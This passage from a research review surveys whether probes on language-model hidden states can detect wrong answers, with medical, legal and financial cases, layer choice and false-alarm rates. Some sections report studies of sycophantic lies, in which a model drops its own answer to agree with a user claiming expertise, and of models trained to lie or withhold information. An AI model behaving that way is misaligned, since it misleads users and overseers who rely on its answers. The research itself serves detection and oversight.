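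Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks on answers to 20,000 TriviaQA questions, with more than 600,000 training examples per model. Without retraining the networks, they tested them on HaluEval, leaving out its supporting passages, and on PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on ordinary right/wrong labels and had it read the end of the answer with no word appended.

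| Model | Test questions | Four-class labels | Ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The four-class probes transferred better in five of six cases. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe did better on TriviaQA but worse on the new datasets, as one would expect if it had learned clues specific to TriviaQA. Qwen's results are weaker evidence about artefacts, because its four-class probe was already much better on TriviaQA.

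The comparison changes both the labels and the token, so some of the benefit may come from the appended word, which could lead the model to evaluate the answer. When the networks read the end of the answer without the word, only Gemma's four-class network still worked well (0.70). The networks for the other two models did not beat chance, so a detector of this kind would also need to append the word when it is used.

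The labels stop a probe from succeeding on the answer alone, but Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could still combine a superficial feature of the answer with the appended word. Suppose that 70% of right answers are short and 70% of wrong ones are long. A probe that predicted "fits" for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False" would be right 70% of the time. A linear probe cannot build this rule from separate signals for length and for the word, but a neural network can. The networks beat the linear probes in five of the six transfer tests, and part of their lead could come from rules like this.

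In another of their experiments, reducing Gemma's hidden states to 64 directions before training the network kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 256 directions, the network lost nothing on PopQA. Compressing hidden states can reduce the number of labels a detector needs, but a test on familiar data may not show how much performance the detector loses on other data.

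### One truth direction or several

Even a probe free of artefacts may not transfer if models represent truth differently in different tasks, as Orgad and colleagues argue they do. The researchers trained probes on each of ten datasets of generated answers, ranging from trivia and mathematics to film reviews, and tested each probe on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but none could fall below it because the researchers replaced any lower value with 1 minus that value, which counted a reversed ranking as a success.

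They then compared the probes with a baseline that needs no training, the lowest score (logit) that the model gave to any token of the exact answer. Probes trained on other datasets rarely beat it, even at the layer and token that worked best on each test dataset, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the result. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific truth signals instead of a universal one. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) also reports sharp drops in performance on new domains, both for SAPLMA and for probes trained to predict semantic entropy.

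Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that when a probe trained on one dataset fails on another, the two datasets may still share a truth direction that the probe missed. They propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in a single domain.

The researchers' main experiments used layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Gemini-3-Pro generated the first four kinds, and the ethical statements came from an existing dataset. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did equally badly when a prompt told the model to pretend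 to be dishonest. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers counted true ones as lies. On that test, a probe should score near 0 if it follows literal truth and near 1 if it follows the user's expectation, but these probes did neither.

A single linear probe trained on all these kinds of data at once did well on each of them. Poulis and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024, in which Junteng Liu and colleagues improved transfer by training on more than 40 datasets. Joint training therefore recovers much of the performance that separate probes lose when they are tested on other kinds of data.

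It is less clear whether the joint probe has found a general signal. If each domain had its own truth direction and the directions did not interfere, their sum would also work in every one of those domains, though it might fail in a new one. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because, when they steered Llama-3.1-8B, the general direction lowered the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the domain-specific directions slightly raised it. They also warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

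Neither side's evidence is ideal for judging how well probes detect ordinary errors. The five kinds of statement were simple enough for probes to score above 0.95 on familiar data, so good transfer among them does not show that a probe catches mistakes about things the model does not know. Sycophancy and pretended dishonesty also differ from ordinary mistakes. Orgad and colleagues used models' own errors, which makes their negative result more relevant, but they did not test a probe trained on all ten datasets together.

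### What low cosines do and don't show

A low cosine between two probes does not always mean poor transfer. In Ying and colleagues' data, probes trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though their cosine with probes trained on empirical facts was near zero. Lee and colleagues take the low cosines between their directions from different datasets, about 0.12 on average, as a sign that the signal is specific to each dataset, but these cosines alone do not show that the directions transfer poorly.

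To discount directions along which hidden states barely vary, Ying and colleagues weighted the cosine by the covariance matrix of the test data, Σ:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The fit is close partly because a probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well. Computing the correlation requires a probe trained on labels from the new domain, so a hospital could not use it to predict transfer before collecting labels.

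Lee and colleagues' dataset directions seem to transfer poorly, regardless of their cosine similarities. Their probes averaged only 0.70 even after adjustment with 500 labels from the new dataset.

### The negation objection

According to Poulis and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on.

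The failure illustrates a general problem with labels, which can coincide with more than one property. Among sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", the true ones are always those that name a matching city and country. A probe trained only on such sentences could learn either property, and testing it on more of them cannot show which one it learned. Adding "not" separates them. The reversed early-layer probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved as if they had learned the match, while middle-layer probes trained on the same sentences handled negation correctly.

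Probing can therefore work despite negation, at least in that model, but a probe can still detect some other property in place of the match. In medicine, a claim that textbooks repeat is usually true. A probe that detected familiar claims would therefore look accurate unless it was tested on claims that are familiar but false, such as outdated recommendations, or true but unfamiliar. Poulis and colleagues also found that transfer worsened when judging a statement took several steps of counting or arithmetic, as checking a drug dose might.

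### Correctness or consistency

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) suggests what detectors rely on outside their training data. The researchers trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They adjusted the models' weights and added a linear probe at the last layer, so their detectors were more flexible than a probe on a fixed model. The questions covered science, arithmetic and medicine (MedMCQA), and the test questions came from topics left out of training.

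They compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how strongly the model favours any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct, but only 0.01 if it is not.

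Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the average correlation on the test topics was 0.73. But on the medical and science questions, the models' predictions of their own accuracy followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option. It never predicted less than 25%, the score for random guessing, although its accuracy was often lower.

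The pattern reversed for arithmetic, where the training and test topics were much more alike. The correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and that this carried over to other datasets. The models learned to track accuracy later, and this worked only on questions close to the training data.

This pattern can arise even if training went well. If nothing in the hidden state separates confident errors from confident right answers on a new topic, a detector can do no better than predict the average accuracy of confident answers, a prediction that depends only on consistency. The problem is still serious in practice, because the detector missed many repeated errors on new medical topics despite training on around 100,000 MedMCQA questions, far more than most medical projects could label. Semantic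 entropy also misses repeated errors, but it needs no labels.

Orgad and colleagues' results on TriviaQA suggest that probes can do more on tasks they were trained on. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and had a probe trained on the same task choose among them. This substantially raised accuracy on questions where Mistral-7B-Instruct usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, so the probe was not just favouring the most frequent answer. Consistent errors were still hard to recognise, however. Probes identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that consistently drew the same wrong answer.

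### Whether more layers help on new data

In theory, averaging over layers should help little with any of these problems, because it cancels only errors that differ between layers, and probes trained on the same examples can all learn the same artefact. In the earlier example of 32 equally good layers with an SNR of 1.4 and a correlation of 0.8, if a new dataset cut the gap between right and wrong answers to a quarter of its size in every layer, the AUROC of a single layer would fall from 0.84 to 0.60, and that of the average would fall from 0.87 to 0.61. Averaging would still raise the AUROC by about 0.01, but this is small compared with the loss of about 0.25.

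Reading more layers could help more if some transfer better than others, as happens with negation, but the detector then has to exclude the layers that fail. Testing every layer on a second dataset, rather than on more examples from the first, is one way to find them. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 in roughly this way, by average AUROC across different kinds of statement. In most of their models, transfer between ordinary statements and sycophantic lies peaked once in the middle layers and again in the late ones, so a detector that reads only a band around the middle could miss useful layers.

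There is little direct evidence. The closest is a comparison by Damirchi and colleagues, who trained on one dataset and tested on others. Their gain of 3 to 5 percentage points from reading all layers at the last token was measured against a fixed middle layer, not a well-chosen one. BEATRICE, a combined detector by Liu, Tang and Tung, adds other signals to one layer's hidden state. These signals helped most on two unfamiliar datasets, but by no more than 0.02, and not all of them came from reading more layers.

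Other multi-layer detectors have been tested for transfer without a single-layer detector for comparison. Luan and colleagues trained their three-layer probe on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA and on questions asked in conversation. Its AUPRC was 5 to 16 points lower than that of probes trained on those datasets, but 20 to 30 points higher than that of baselines that use the model's output probabilities.

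Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained and tested DRIFT on every pairing of their six datasets. When the test dataset differed from the training dataset, the AUROC averaged 0.50, which is chance. Three of the five probes trained on other datasets tended to rank HaluBench answers backwards, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.35. Several of these probes were no better than chance on their own datasets, so they had learned little that could transfer. DRIFT's four layers beat the best single layer by 0.017 on HaluBench and 0.011 on TruthfulQA, but only when the training and test examples came from the same dataset.

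Guo and colleagues also trained and tested their probes on the same benchmark when they measured the gains from averaging, and Lee and colleagues ran their transfer tests with a single layer, not with LayerMix. None of these studies compares a plain average over layers with a well-chosen single layer on a dataset used neither to train the probes nor to choose the layer. Researchers could do this with existing methods by training probes at every layer on one set of generated answers, choosing a layer on a second set, and testing both that layer and the average on a third.

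## Evidence from medical questions and clinical cases

Transfer tests usually change several things at once, such as the topic, the writing style and the source of the wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues tried to separate these changes within medicine. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which follows the format of the US medical licensing examination, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each one in four styles, with a correct and a wrong version in each style. They labelled the resulting 4,000 texts using the answer key.

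### Changing the writing style

For each of four models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B), Mishra and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on 400 textbook-style questions and tested them on the other 100 questions in all four styles. The table shows the average AUROC across the models.

| Style | Typical wording | AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Formal, complete sentences | 0.775 | – |
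| Patient | Plain language, often about oneself or a relative | 0.728 | 0.047 |
| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 0.631 | 0.144 |

On textbook questions, AUROC ranged from 0.733 for the smallest model to 0.802 for Llama, with a margin of error of about 0.06. It was lower by an average of 0.095 on the other three styles. Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models, which is a problem for hospitals because much of their text resembles these notes.

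A rewriting model can spoil such a benchmark by correcting the wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues had two other AI models check for this. Removing the questions with doubtful rewrites changed the average loss by less than 0.003, even when the filter rejected 40% of the wrong answers. When Gemini 3 Flash, instead of Claude, rewrote 100 of the questions, the loss was 0.079.

Training on all four styles helped where the probe was weakest. With the layer held fixed, it raised AUROC on the three unfamiliar styles by an average of 0.061, and on clinical notes by more than 0.12 in two of the models. But variety itself mattered little, since a probe trained on the mixture averaged 0.729 across all four styles and one trained on the patient style alone averaged 0.728. On clinical notes, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.070 higher than logistic regression, perhaps because it adapts less closely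 to the training style.

In one of its most confident mistakes, the Llama probe gave the top score to an answer that blamed a patient's hand pain on the immune system attacking the cartilage. That explanation would suit rheumatoid arthritis, but the patient had osteoarthritis. In another, the probe gave the lowest possible score to a correct answer stating that bromocriptine was not the likely cause of a patient's symptoms. Mishra and colleagues found that the probes systematically rejected correct statements containing a negation, a weakness that critics had already found with simpler factual sentences.

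### Changing the specialty or the question collection

Detectors trained on some specialties worked nearly as well on others. Mishra and colleagues used existing labels that assigned 351 of the questions to 15 specialties. They trained on seven specialties and tested on the other eight, and over five random splits AUROC fell by an average of only 0.031. Performance still varied by specialty, with AUROC pooled over models and styles ranging from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology, where a few laboratory values are often enough to make the diagnosis. A detector could therefore work poorly in one specialty even if its overall AUROC is high.

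The probes' performance fell much more on other question collections. Mishra and colleagues tested the MedQA probes, without retraining, on the medical parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on MedMCQA, a collection drawn from Indian medical entrance examinations.

| Test questions | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, held out | 100 | 0.775 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 500 | 0.653 |
| MedMCQA | 500 | 0.561 |
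| MedMCQA, questions rewritten as patient cases | 100 | 0.559 |
| MedMCQA, questions and answers rewritten | 100 | 0.727 |

The loss was 0.12 on MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA. MedMCQA questions average 14 words, while MedQA questions describe a patient at length, so the difference in format might have explained the drop. To test this, Mishra and colleagues had Claude rewrite 100 MedMCQA questions as patient cases of about 58 words, without changing the answers. AUROC did not improve. Within MMLU, subjects with short questions even transferred better than those with long ones. Format, style and specialty could not explain the drop, so the researchers concluded that it probably came from how MedMCQA's wrong options were written.

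The last row of the table suggests answer length as another explanation. AUROC rose to 0.727 when Claude rewrote the answers as well as the questions, but Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts and 0.52 on MedQA's original options. A probe trained and tested on the original options averaged 0.653.

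That is the same figure as for MMLU. Mishra and colleagues argue that answer length does not affect their comparisons because they built all the inputs in the same way. This is true of the comparisons between styles and specialties, but the MedMCQA questions kept their original answers, and the MMLU questions apparently did too. The loss on MMLU may therefore occur largely because the answers lack traces of Claude's rewriting, which would still leave a loss of about 0.09 on MedMCQA. Some of the advantage of rewritten answers may be legitimate, since a full sentence gives a model more to judge than a two-word option. Still, 0.65 is probably a better estimate than 0.775 of how well these probes judge ordinary examination answers.

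### Questions from real patients

Mishra and colleagues also tested the probes on 84 questions posted on Reddit and answered by verified doctors. Claude extracted one correct claim from each doctor's reply, then changed as little as possible to make a false version. Each test input paired the patient's original post with one of the two claims.

AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen and 0.680 for Llama, close to the results on patient-style text that Claude wrote. It was lower for Gemma-3-4B, at 0.606, and for Gemma-2-2B, at 0.542, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Word count alone scored near chance here (0.51), so for the two larger models these results are better evidence of a real signal than those from the main benchmark.

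But negation may also have helped the probes, because Claude made some of the false claims by negating true ones, and these probes tend to rate negated claims as wrong. Mishra and colleagues also chose the layer using the same 84 questions they used for testing, which favours the probes. The questions came from patients, but the claims did not come from a model answering them.

### Many good layers at home, fewer elsewhere

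The best layers for textbook questions were layer 15 of 26, 25 of 34, 23 of 28 and 29 of 32. Mishra and colleagues examined 13 to 17 layers per model and typically found about eight that were statistically tied with the best. These were usually in the upper half of the network. With 200 test items, this is a loose standard for a tie, because two layers' scores could differ by several hundredths and still have overlapping margins of error.

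The choice among these layers mattered much more when the style changed. Mishra and colleagues calculated the average loss for the three unfamiliar styles under three rules for choosing the layer:

| How the layer is chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Separately for each style, on the test questions | 0.095 |
| One layer per model, best on average over all four styles | 0.080 |
| One layer per model, using textbook questions only | 0.160 |

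The second rule has the smallest loss partly because the loss is measured from accuracy on textbook questions, and this rule gives up some of that accuracy. A user with no labelled examples in the new style can use only the third rule, which raised the loss for Gemma-2-2B from 0.064 to 0.177. Layers that look interchangeable on familiar questions can differ considerably on clinical notes.

The rule for choosing the layer also affects the main conclusion. Mishra and colleagues describe the truth direction as largely robust to style because the loss on MedMCQA was about twice the loss from changing style. However, they measured the MedMCQA and MMLU losses at a layer chosen on MedQA, and the style loss at the best layer for each style. When the layer is chosen on textbook questions in every case, the style loss is 0.16, which is more than the 0.12 for MMLU and not far below the 0.21 for MedMCQA.

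Choosing layers on the test questions also inflates the scores. With shuffled training labels, the best layer still had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the style.

These results suggest that averaging over layers might help in medicine, but Mishra and colleagues never combined layers, so the benefit is untested. Accuracy often dipped in the middle layers for the clinical-note and colloquial styles, so a fixed band around the middle might be a poor choice for them.

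### Answers that the models wrote themselves

The probes above classified answers from an examiner or a rewriting model. Mrykhin and Malykh instead had Qwen3 models answer MedQA questions with a single letter and trained probes to predict whether the letter was right. They trained on 8,000 questions and tested on 1,273. They also tried adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input and training them together with the probe, to make errors easier to detect from the hidden state.

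| Model | Linear probe | With added vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.514 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.700 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.737 | 0.838 |

The gain for the largest model, 0.10, is far larger than the gain from averaging layers in most of the comparison experiments, even though the probe still uses a single layer. However, training takes a lot of compute because every step requires running the language model. The added vectors might also overfit with a few hundred labels instead of 8,000.

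Mrykhin and Malykh trained two versions of a detector for Gemma-3-12B on trivia and school mathematics and tested them on MedQA. The linear probe scored 0.512 and the version with added vectors scored 0.527, so neither carried over to medical questions. On this evidence, a hospital could not expect a detector trained on trivia to catch medical errors.

In *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs*, Berkowitz, Kivelson and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict answers directly from a fixed model's hidden states, rather than to check the model's answers. Their framework, PING, matched or exceeded the accuracy of the models' written answers on general and medical benchmarks, including MedMCQA, and its confidence scores were much better calibrated.

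The most striking test of PING used a model whose developers had trained it to withhold medical information. The model's written answers scored zero on MedMCQA, yet PING recovered 87% of the performance lost through that training. As in Jayabahu's experiments with lying models, the information was still in the model but no longer appeared in its output. We can infer little from this about ordinary errors, because a model that gets a dose wrong, unlike one trained to withhold it, may never have learned the right dose. Disagreement between a probe and a model's answer might serve as a warning, but PING's benchmark score does not measure how often that warning would be right.

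### Recognising a dangerous case and recognising a missed one

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested probes on triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs help. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 cases, half written by a doctor and half taken from real messages about patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Doctors judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, an overdose or a suicide risk. The model replied in free text, and a program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911". By this measure, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards.

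Basu and colleagues then trained probes to separate hazardous from harmless cases, using the hidden state averaged over all input tokens. The probes worked at all 28 layers, with AUROCs from 0.954 at layer 3 to 0.982 at layer 23. At layer 23, they also tried to separate the hazards the model had caught from those it had missed, using the difference between the two groups' average hidden states.

| | Hazardous or harmless | Caught or missed |
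|---|---|---|
| What the label describes | The patient's case | The model's reply |
| Cases compared | 144 and 256 | 65 and 79 |
| AUROC | 0.954–0.982 | 0.814 |

The first label does not depend on the model's reply. A probe that predicts it perfectly gives a high score to every dangerous case, including those the model handled well, so the probe alone cannot tell a good reply from a bad one. The second label concerns the model's errors, and the signal for it was much weaker.

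The first probe could still help catch errors if a system raised an alarm whenever the probe detected a hazard but the reply offered only reassurance. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor of this kind. The probe would then be a second triage system trained on doctors' labels. It would need to do better than an ordinary text classifier trained on the same labels, but they did not compare the two.

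A text classifier might do very well on these cases, since the lowest layer already scored 0.964, before the model had done much processing. Of the 200 doctor-written cases, 132 contained a hazard, compared with 12 of the 200 real messages, so a classifier that detected only whether a doctor had invented the case would have an AUROC of 0.83. Basu and colleagues did not report separate AUROCs for the two sources, so it is unclear how much of the 0.982 reflects recognising danger. The flat curve over 28 layers is what one would expect if the probes relied partly on writing style.

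The score of 0.814 also has problems. Basu and colleagues appear to have tested the direction on the same 144 cases they used to compute it, which usually makes a score too high. The labels are doubtful too. The search program looked for advice addressed to the patient, so it missed replies such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better program counted 105 hazards as caught, which leaves 39 misses instead of 79. The model had therefore probably recognised about half of the hazards labelled "missed", and the direction may partly separate one way of phrasing advice from another.

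### Steering towards the right decision

If a hidden state shows that a case is dangerous, shifting that state in the right direction might correct the model's reply. Basu and colleagues tried this by adding the caught-minus-missed direction at layer 23, and compared it with adding a random direction. They also tried a similar direction at layer 22.

| Direction and strength | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Caught hazards lost (of 65) |
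|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Layer 23, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Layer 22, strength 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Layer 22, strength 5 | 16 | 5 |

At strength 1, the chosen direction did no better than a random one. At strength 5, steering along the chosen direction led the model to detect 10 more hazards overall, while the random direction led it to detect 6 fewer, so the direction does seem to matter when steering is strong. At strength 10, steering corrected 24% of the misses. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength, and they did not report how many harmless cases the steered model began to treat as urgent. Making the model more cautious in general would also correct misses, but it would cause false alarms.

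Two other methods did worse. One identified features of the hidden state at layer 14 that were more active in hazardous cases, and held 20 of them at their average level in cases the model had caught. This changed no decisions. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensated, and they propose steering several layers together. The change may also have been too small, since it altered only 20 of 16,384 features and set them to ordinary values. The other method used Steerling-8B, a model built to let users adjust named concepts inside it. Adjusting concepts related to the hazard corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 catches. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 catches.

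*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for medical reasoning. The researchers sampled ten worked answers to each question, sorted the wrong ones by type of failure, partly with an AI model, and probed every layer of a Llama and a Qwen model. The probes could identify the types of failure, but adding a fixed direction to the hidden states did not correct them. The probes also needed few inputs. The researchers first reduced each hidden state to 50 numbers, and using 20 or 100 instead changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point. This is encouraging for projects with few labels, although the result concerns types of failure, not the detection of wrong answers in general.

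For a detector, failed steering is no great loss, since a warning can still send the case to a nurse.

### How well supported is a claim?

Medical claims can be true but poorly supported, or well supported at one time and later overturned. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether the strength of the evidence behind a claim can be read from a model's hidden states. He collected 20,611 claims with grades from three systems, converted the grades to a four-level scale, and trained linear probes on 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including general models and models with extra medical or reasoning training.

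The probes had a median AUROC of 0.718. Their accuracy rose over roughly the first third of the layers and then stayed flat, so the best layer was almost arbitrary. Among six Qwen3 models, it lay from 36% to 100% of the way through the network. The probes graded claims correctly 47% of the time. When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to grade the same claims in words, they were right about 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected by chance.

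Tayebi Arasteh concludes from control experiments that the signal is largely a matter of vocabulary. The results count against the idea that the models encode how strong the evidence is but fail to express it. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters scored 0.789, well above the probes, and adding the hidden states made it worse for every model. A probe trained on two of the grading systems scored 0.520 on the third, and within a single source the probes scored only 0.599.

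This result is a reason for caution about layer sweeps. A linear probe could detect the signal throughout the upper two thirds of 22 models, but the signal was mostly information available from the words of the claim.

The comparison with the word counter may slightly understate how well the probes can perform. Tayebi Arasteh used a common default regularisation strength, which Lee and colleagues found far too weak for hidden states. Overfitting would explain why adding hidden states to a good classifier lowered its score. It might also explain why the smallest model did best, since larger models have longer hidden states, which give the probe more weights to fit. Stronger regularisation could narrow the gap between the probes and the word counter, but it would not obviously make the signal transfer between grading systems.

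Tayebi Arasteh also checked whether the evidence probes were actually detecting truth. In the full collection, the evidence direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 0.842, because strongly graded claims and false claims often came from the same source, a list of medical practices that later trials had overturned. After he balanced the data so that grade and truth were unrelated, the AUROC fell to 0.504. Any medical test set that draws true and false claims from different sources could produce the same misleading result. Steering models along the evidence direction changed their expressed certainty no more than steering along a random direction.

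### Law and finance

There are few comparable tests in other high-stakes fields. In finance, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses hidden states to detect wrong answers to numerical questions, where mistakes often arise over several steps of calculation. It found only one earlier case study of this approach in finance. In law, *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026) uses internal signals to classify legal texts more reliably. Neither field seems to have a published comparison between using one layer and using many.

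Such a comparison would have to account for different types of error. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined errors in answers about long financial documents and found that detection worked much better for some types than for others, which the overall accuracy hid. The researchers proposed a two-stage detector that first decides whether an answer contains an error and then identifies its type. If different layers were better at detecting different types of error, combining layers would help more with such data than with a collection of uniform facts. Poulis and colleagues found that arithmetic becomes readable in later layers than simple facts do, which gives some reason to expect this in finance.

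Labels are harder to define in legal work. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) tested AI agents on legal questions and checked their reasoning as well as their final answers. On average, 68% of correct answers rested on reasoning with at least one substantive legal error, such as a wrong deadline or a misread hierarchy of laws. A probe trained on final answers would learn to treat most of this faulty reasoning as sound. A lawyer would have to read the whole chain of reasoning to label it properly, so expert labels would be even scarcer than for a test with an answer key. The same problem could arise in medicine whenever a model reaches the right diagnosis for a wrong reason.

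### What nobody has tested yet

The largest gap is in detecting errors in free-form clinical answers. In all the medical error-detection tests above except the triage study, each answer was an option, a letter or a short claim, and was either right or wrong. A reply to a patient may contain ten statements, one of which is dangerous. The triage model wrote free text, but the study probed its processing of the patient's case, not of the reply. A better test would use the chatbot answers that Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators checked section by section.

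Those answers came from chatbots whose hidden states couldn't be read, and a hospital that buys access to a commercial model normally can't read its hidden states either. One possible workaround is to feed the finished answer to an open model and probe the open model's hidden states. Mrykhin and Malykh tried this on trivia questions, building a detector on each of four models and testing it on answers from all four. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the one built on Qwen3-32B was usually the best of the four, whichever model wrote the answers. Nobody appears to have repeated this with medical answers, and an open model could easily make the same mistakes as the commercial model.

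Real clinical records are nearly absent as well. The 200 Medicaid messages come closest, but they contain only 12 hazards. With so few, an AUROC estimate would have a standard error of about 0.08 if the true value were 0.80, which is too large to distinguish a useful detector from a mediocre one. Real records also contain abbreviations, copied passages and contradictory entries, which are mostly missing even from exam questions rewritten as clinical notes.

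The evidence is also limited by model size. The largest model in the main study of medical truth probes had 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the study of models' own MedQA answers had 32 billion. The evidence-strength probes were tested on models with up to 70 billion, but they did not detect errors. The strongest current models are much more capable than any of these, so their remaining mistakes may be of a different kind.

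No medical study has compared a layer average with a single layer, whether with thousands of labels or with a few dozen. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on just 80 rewritten MedMCQA questions and got an average AUROC of 0.766, almost the same as with 400 MedQA questions. This is weak evidence that so few labels are enough, because they tested the MedMCQA probes on only 20 questions and chose the best layer on those same questions. Choosing the best of about 15 layers this way could raise the AUROC by more than 0.05 by chance.

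Their benchmark is public, however, and would allow a first comparison. Running all 4,000 texts through a model takes four to six hours on one graphics processor, and the probes can then be trained on an ordinary computer. The test set would have to be larger than theirs. If averaging raises AUROC by 0.02, and the estimates for the average and the single layer have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference with 100 test questions would be about 0.02, as large as the gain itself. Using all 500 questions, each tested by probes that had not seen it, would reduce the standard error to about 0.01, just enough to detect the gain on textbook questions. The same probes could then be run on clinical notes, where the choice of layer seems to matter most.

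## From a probe score to a decision about an answer

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but a hospital has to decide which answers to check. That requires a cut-off. The system flags every answer with an error score above the cut-off for review. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the system flags. False alarms are correct answers that it flags.

### What an AUROC means in false alarms

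Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in both groups. For an AUROC of A, the gap between the group averages is d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. A cut-off that catches 90 of the wrong answers lies 1.28 standard deviations below their average score, so the number of false alarms is

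900 × Φ(1.28 − d).

The last column of the table shows a different policy, in which reviewers have time to check only 100 answers and choose the ones with the highest scores.

| AUROC | False alarms when catching 90 errors | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Errors found by checking 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 692 | 12% | 21 |
| 0.78 | 518 | 15% | 36 |
| 0.839 | 408 | 18% | 44 |
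| 0.865 | 352 | 20% | 49 |
| 0.954 | 122 | 42% | 71 |

The first two rows are close to what Mishra and colleagues measured on medical questions, with the original answer options and with rewritten ones. The last row is LayerMix's average on supplied answers. Averaging 32 similar layers could plausibly raise performance from 0.839 to 0.865, which would remove 56 false alarms or find five more errors for the same amount of checking. That gain is worth having if it takes almost no extra computation, but reviewers would still have to read 442 answers to catch 90 errors.

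At an AUROC of 0.78, the system flags 608 of the 1,000 answers. Ten of the 392 that pass are wrong, an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 10% overall. Users may wrongly assume that unflagged answers have been verified. Lee and colleagues warn of this risk in healthcare and law, and recommend using their detector only alongside human checks. Mishra and colleagues say an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 is not good enough for monitoring answers that go to patients.

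False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a detector with an AUROC of 0.954 would catch nine of them but also flag 134 right answers, so only 6% of its flags would be correct.

Real scores are not exactly normally distributed. Lee and colleagues rejected normality for both right and wrong answers in all nine of their model-dataset combinations. The formula still gives reasonable estimates. At 90% recall, it predicts that LayerMix would raise 23% fewer false alarms than the middle layer, and Lee and colleagues report 15–20% fewer.

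### Setting the cut-off takes labels too

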